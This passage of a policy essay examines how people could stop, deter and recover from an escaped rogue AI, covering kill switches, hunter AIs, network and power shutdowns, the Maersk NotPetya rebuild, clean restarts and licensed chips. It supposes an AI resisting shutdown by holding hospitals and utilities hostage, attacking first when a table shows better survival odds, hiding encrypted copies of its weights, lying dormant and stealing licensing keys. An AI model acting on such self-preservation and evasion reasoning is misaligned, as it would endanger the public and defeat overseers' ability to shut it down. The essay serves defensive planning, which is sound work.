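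A rogue AI could also protect itself by taking over services that people cannot do without. An AI that ran hospital records, payments or water pumps could threaten to stop them. Even without a threat, officials would hesitate to shut down the AI if that would also shut down the hospitals. The best protection is to have replacements ready. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would have to consider requiring companies to move essential work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The earlier version would be a poor choice if it had the same flaw. The players in the RAND exercise also wanted backups for finance, food and health care.

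An AI might also attack first, for example by disrupting the communications or power supply of the people preparing to stop it. Suppose it cares only about surviving, and compares its chances if it waits with its chances if it attacks.

| Preparations | Chance of survival if it waits | Chance of survival if it attacks first | Better choice for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow orders, vulnerable infrastructure | 80% | 30% | Wait |
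| Fast orders, vulnerable infrastructure | 20% | 30% | Attack |
| Fast orders, protected infrastructure | 20% | 5% | Wait |

These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate a real danger. Making a shutdown quicker and more certain could provoke an attack if people had not first protected the systems they would need afterward. Governments should therefore install manual controls and backup communications before they advertise a faster kill switch. They could instead keep the switch secret, but an AI that discovered it might attack without warning.

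### Could a threat deter the AI?

Making the threat public could also help. An AI that expects people to shut it down if it misbehaves, and to leave it running otherwise, has a reason to behave. Hendrycks and colleagues apply this logic to deterring governments, but it could also apply to an AI.

The threat would probably work best before an escape, while the AI still had something to lose. Once people have decided to delete every copy, the AI gains nothing by obeying and might as well fight. To deter an AI that has already escaped, people would have to offer it something for stopping, such as a promise to keep a stored copy and perhaps run it again one day under supervision. The AI Kill Switch Act, if it passed, would require a company to preserve the weights after a shutdown order, presumably so that investigators could study them. But keeping a stored copy is dangerous, and the AI might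 not believe the promise.

The AI would also have to believe that the threatened measure would work and that people would use it. A threat to black out a continent is not very convincing if the blackout would kill millions of people and leave the AI's own generators running. A capable AI could read the published doubts about these measures. A threat to disconnect a few data centers within minutes is more believable, though it would deter only an AI that still depended on them.

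Even a believable threat would not deter an AI that did not care about its future. In the study of self-preservation described earlier, agents mentioned their task nearly as often as their own fate, so some might accept deletion if they could finish their task first. Deterrence would also require an understanding of what the AI wanted and a way to talk to it, neither of which the players in the RAND exercise had.

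Copies of the AI might not all make the same choice. If 999 copies accepted an offer and one refused, people would have to know that the refusal came from that copy alone, or they would punish the others for it. They would also have to detect the refusal before that copy spread again. Deterrence therefore depends on quick and reliable evidence, which officials would lack at the start of an escape.

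## Combining the measures and restarting without bringing the AI back

No single measure looks likely to remove an entrenched AI, so people would probably have to combine several. Vermeer sketches a strategy in which hunter AIs first try to eradicate the rogue AI, and an internet shutdown then makes it harder for any surviving copies to spread and coordinate. HEMP is the absolute last resort, mainly for an AI that also controls robots or other machines. Vermeer warns that even the whole sequence might not be enough.

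### Which measures help each other

Vermeer's order starts with the least destructive measure, which makes sense if that measure might work alone. It also lets the hunters travel over the network while it is still running. But their arrival would warn the rogue AI, which could copy itself to new places while it still had good connections. Once the shutdown began, the hunters would lose contact with their operators and could not reach machines they had not already entered.

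It might be better to close the borders between regions first and leave the networks inside each region running. Hunters could then work from a clean data center in each region, under local supervisors. Governments would have to prepare both beforehand, but the AI could not easily get back into a region that the hunters had cleaned.

Suppose there are 50 regions, and each search has a 90% chance of removing every copy in its region. If the borders are open and one surviving copy can reinfect every region before the next search, all 50 searches have to succeed in the same round, which has about a 0.5% chance of happening. If the borders are closed, cleaned regions stay clean, and there is a 95% chance that all 50 are clean after three rounds. The 95% figure is too optimistic if the hunters overlook the same hiding places every time.

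Other pairs of measures also help each other in some ways and conflict in others.

| Pair | How they help each other | How they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Hunters and a network shutdown | Closed borders keep cleaned regions clean | A complete shutdown strands the hunters |
| A network shutdown and power cuts | The AI cannot send its weights away while a site runs on backup power | Engineers need communications to restart the grid |
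| Hunters and power cuts | Hunters can find the buildings that need switching off | A hunter cannot search a computer that is off |
| Hunters and digital vermin | Vermin slow the AI down | Vermin use up computing power that the hunters need |
| A network shutdown and bombing | The AI cannot escape over the network after the first explosion | Governments have trouble explaining the attack to one another |
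| A blackout and HEMP | Both could deprive the AI of grid power | Electronics withstand a pulse better when they are switched off |
| Hunters and HEMP | None | The pulse destroys computers that the hunters run on |

HEMP combines badly with almost every other measure, because it would destroy computers while people still needed them to find the last copies of the AI. It makes little sense as the final measure in a strategy whose earlier measures depend on electronics.

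### Why a pause does not finish the job

A blackout or network shutdown holds the AI back only while it lasts. A copy of the AI on an unplugged hard drive is as dangerous after a year as on the first day, and one missed drive is enough to restart the spread.

Finding every stored copy would be extremely hard. A 1.56-terabyte file is easy to notice, but an AI could split it into a thousand pieces, each the size of a film, and encrypt them so that they look like random data. Reading a full 20-terabyte drive takes more than a day at ordinary speeds, and searchers might not recognize the pieces even after reading them.

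If the rogue AI began as a published model such as Kimi K3, thousands of people might lawfully have copies of the original file. Investigators would have to work out whether the fault was in the weights or in the instructions and memory one agent had built up. If it was in the weights, any downloaded copy could start another outbreak.

People could miss running copies too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "shadow population" of agents that keep running without oversight after a company believes it has shut them down. A shutdown record is therefore weak evidence that the agents have stopped.

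But nobody can run a stored copy without enough chips, and chips are easier to find than files. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) warns that each generation of models brings self-copying closer to being possible on cheaper machines, so guarding the chips will probably become less effective over time.

### How much work a rebuild takes

The best-documented large recovery is that of the Danish shipping company Maersk, where a destructive program called NotPetya spread through the network on June 27, 2017. Adam Banks, Maersk's security chief at the time, described what followed in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO* (2025). Maersk had 16,500 servers and 65,000 staff devices, and shutting down the network took six to eight hours. Only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked. Internet phones had stopped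 working, and the index to the company's backups was on an infected server.

Banks decided to rebuild the infected systems rather than clean them, and thinks this saved eight to ten days. Maersk's chairman, quoted by CIO Dive, said the company reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Rebuilding all of Maersk's technology took five weeks, according to Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation*, and Banks says the business needed three months to get fully back online. He puts the cost at $700 million, not counting lost revenue.

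Maersk also needed luck to recover. It had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that record who may log in to what. The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the Most Devastating Cyber Attack in History* explains that NotPetya ruined all of them except one in Africa, which a power cut had taken offline. Accounts differ on whether it was in Ghana or Nigeria. Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) quotes a report that the connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so employees carried the drive to London by way of Nigeria. Banks says the company jet collected it from Lagos. The surviving data saved up to four weeks. A power cut could also preserve a stored copy of a rogue AI.

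About 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM joined Maersk's own technology team of 2,000. If they all worked through the ten days, each reinstalled computer took about 2.4 days of one person's work. At that rate, a million technicians would need eight months to rebuild 100 million computers. The estimate is crude, since nobody has published the hours worked, and automatic installation could make the job much faster.

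A worldwide rebuild would be harder in other ways. Maersk sent its clean software around the world over the networks of Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte, which were still working. After a global outbreak, those companies would be rebuilding too, and their staff would have no time to help anyone else.

NotPetya also did not adapt to the recovery, but a rogue AI might attack the tools people use to rebuild. In March 2026 attackers wiped devices at the medical technology company Stryker. They seem to have used Intune, a Microsoft service for managing all of a company's devices from one place, according to a source quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Such a service could quickly reinstall software on thousands of computers, but an AI that controlled it could use it to infect them all again. An expert told Assured Intelligence (2026) that Stryker might need weeks to stabilize and another three to six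 months to return to normal.

### A clean restart, step by step

People would first create small islands, each with its own power and network and no connection to anything they had not checked. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) asks operators of essential services to be able to run their vital systems in isolation for three months. The directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), which agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand helped write, explains how. Vital systems must not share switches, routers or computers with anything else. Operators also have to find hidden dependencies, such as a control room that gets the time or checks passwords through the office network.

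The 2026 guidance illustrates this with a fictional power company that isolates itself in five steps. It blocks remote workers, then remote access from its own offices, then every link between its control systems and ordinary computers. Next it drops its less important links to other power companies, and finally it disconnects completely. After an outbreak, the company could reverse these steps, with a check before each one.

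Staff would then rebuild each island's computers from offline backups. They would also have to check the firmware, the built-in software that starts a machine before its operating system loads, because it can survive a disk wipe. A typical firmware chip is tens of thousands of times too small to hold a large model's weights, but it could hold a short program that fetches them from somewhere else.

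Choosing a backup would be difficult because an older one is more likely to predate the AI but lacks recent records and security fixes. Staff could restore old versions of the programs, add the fixes from a trusted source, and then bring back recent records as plain data. But if the AI had written commercial software before anyone suspected it, even an official release might contain a back door.

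Power would return in the same cautious way. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, practiced this on Plum Island, off Long Island, where it could run a small separate grid. In a seven-day exercise in November 2018, described by Defense One (2018), players had to bring power to an important site, one substation at a time, from the only utility still working, and keep that utility free of malware. DARPA's *Power Grid Cyber Security* warns that an attacker may keep attacking during the recovery, so the program developed separate emergency networks and tools to detect altered settings. T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* notes that no group of utilities has ever had to restart without power, phones or the internet after a cyberattack. The Energy Department still trains utilities in a successor exercise, according to the Idaho National Laboratory.

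Each island's operators would next have to convince the others that it was clean. Banks have a model for this in the G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice*, which advises companies on reconnecting to a hacked partner they have cut off. The partner investigates, restores its systems to a trusted state, and gives its clients evidence that the threat is gone, ideally with help from an independent firm. Then a few clients reconnect and run tests. The group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice Technical Annex* (2026) recommends low-value test payments, close monitoring, and a plan for returning to the previous stage if something looks wrong.

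Joining the islands would be the most dangerous step. If 100 islands each had a 99% chance of being clean, the chance that all of them were clean would be only 37%. Engineers should join a few at a time and wait before adding more, so that a hidden copy could infect only a small group. Large clusters of AI chips should come back last, because the AI needs them to run and most services don't.

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that isolated systems miss security updates and that staff will rely on USB drives, which can carry malware. The machines that scan those drives will also be out of date. Staff should keep testing the barrier by trying to send messages across it, because one forgotten cable can reconnect isolated systems without anyone noticing.

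### How would anyone know the AI was gone?

Nobody could be certain that every infected machine had been found. If inspectors checked 3,000 machines chosen at random and found nothing, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 were infected. Among 10 million machines, that would still allow almost 10,000 infected ones. If only one machine were infected, inspectors would have to check 95% of all machines to have a 95% chance of finding it, even with a test that never failed.

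The longer the AI shows no sign of activity, the stronger the evidence that no copies are running. If a running copy has a 20% chance each month of giving itself away, perhaps by stealing computing power or contacting another copy, it has about a 7% chance of staying hidden for a year. But a patient AI might do almost nothing for a year, and a stored copy gives no sign at all.

Officials would therefore need a different reason to lift the emergency, such as confidence that they could stop a new outbreak while it was small. If the number of copies doubled every day, one copy would become 32 after five days and about 1,000 after ten. Officials could reasonably reopen the network if drills showed that monitoring would detect an outbreak within five days and that crews could disconnect the affected sites the same day. Without that ability, they would have to hope that no copy had survived, even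 after a thorough search.

### Chips that need permission to run

Milder measures would be much more useful if people could stop AI chips without finding them first. Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, suggested to Hall that each data center chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and shut down if the message did not arrive. This would stop even a chip in a hidden, shielded room, which an ordinary "off" signal might never reach.

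*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a design in which thousands of small circuits on each chip control essential operations. Each circuit produces a random number, and the authority returns a license signed with a secret key and valid only for that number. The circuit checks the signature and allows a fixed amount of work, after which its part of the chip stops. Someone trying to unlock the chip would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Petrie calculates that 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

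The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so after a blackout every chip would stay locked until officials had inspected the building and issued a license. Licensing would also make a network shutdown far more effective, because chips that could not receive new licenses would stop by themselves.

Choosing how long each license should last is hard. Nitzberg's one-minute license would stop a rogue AI almost at once, but a brief network fault would also stop a hospital's AI. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried drives as a backup, but that would give a fast-spreading AI time to make many more copies. Hospitals and other essential users could have longer licenses, though a rogue AI would then have a good reason to break into hospitals.

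A license also lets a chip run any program, so the authority could unknowingly keep licensing a rogue AI that posed as an ordinary customer. Petrie aims mainly to prevent the unauthorized use of more than 10,000 chips, but a rogue AI needs only about 20. Unlocking 20 chips would still be difficult, but the AI might need to do it only once.

Similar technology is already common. CNAS (2024) points out that iPhones use security hardware to block unauthorized apps and that Google uses it to check the chips in its data centers. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) describes a RAND proposal in which a license would cover a set number of calculations, so a chip would not need a constant connection.

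The politics are less favorable. Nvidia opposes kill switches in its chips ("No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware"), according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act. The bill includes a clause that it may not be read as requiring a kill switch. It could instead lead to chips that report their location to within about 50 miles, based on how long a signal takes to travel. Companies could add this through a software update, and it would at least give searchers a better list of places to look.

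### Breakers and agreements

A mechanical breaker, like the hand-operated shutoffs suggested earlier for large grid connections, is much simpler. A worker could padlock it open, and no software could close it again. The Australian Signals Directorate already says that less trusted networks should not be able to control the backup power of vital systems. Epoch AI has mapped 86 sites that hold 44% of the world's AI computing power. Ten trained people per site, only 860 in total, would be enough to have someone at every breaker day and night.

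Owners would still have to be willing to use the breakers. Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch even where one is easy to build, because a shutdown costs them money and helps their competitors. An agreement that made competitors shut down together would remove part of that problem.

Governments could make similar agreements with one another before a crisis, setting out what evidence would trigger a disconnection, how they would confirm the message, and which inspectors could check the result. The 2026 isolation guidance shows that five close allies can agree on technical advice. An agreement between China and the United States on when to close their data centers matters most, but it is much harder to imagine.

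The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, wants to go much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a halt led by the United States and China that might last for decades. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². Governments would locate chips through sales records, power use, inspections and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored site.

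The limit on chips would help against an AI that had already spread. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, slightly too little for Kimi K3. A rogue AI of that size would have to enter a monitored site, link several small groups of chips over a network, or shrink itself. Closing the network would make linking chips much harder. But newer chips have more memory relative to their speed, and smaller models keep improving, so governments would have to lower the limit repeatedly.

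The ban on training would not affect capable models that people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues also admit that their plan would mean giving up useful AI, cost industry money, risk leaking secrets and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. They say the political will for it does not yet exist. Chip tracking and inspections would be worth having even without the halt.

### Objections to building better switches

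A government could misuse any switch. Officials who controlled licenses could stop the chips of a newspaper, an opposition party or a foreign rival, and call it a safety measure. Iran's shutdowns are a good reason to take this risk seriously. Dividing the secret key among several countries, as Petrie suggests, would make abuse harder. If each license needed signatures from any three of five countries, no single government could switch off everyone else's chips, as it could by refusing to sign if all five signatures were required.

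An enemy who attacked the same system and destroyed every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips, so Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places. Theft could be worse, because a rogue AI with the key could license its own chips forever. If it also disrupted the real authority, everyone else's chips would stop while its own kept running. Using a separate key for each batch of chips would limit the damage. Mechanical breakers avoid this danger, although a dishonest employee could still misuse one.

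Some shutdowns would also be false alarms. If each of the 86 mapped sites had one mistaken shutdown every ten years, there would be almost nine a year in total. Data centers could probably tolerate that if customers had somewhere else to run their work. A mistake by a worldwide licensing authority would be far more serious, since it could stop the AI at every hospital and power company at once.

Old chips are the hardest problem for a license system. If the world's stock kept tripling every year, as it did in 2025, chips without the feature would make up only a ninth of the total two years after all new chips began to include it. But they would still exist, and buying back just those sold by the end of 2025 would cost about $625 billion at the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s. It would be cheaper to keep the old chips in inspected buildings with mechanical breakers until the chips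 wore out.
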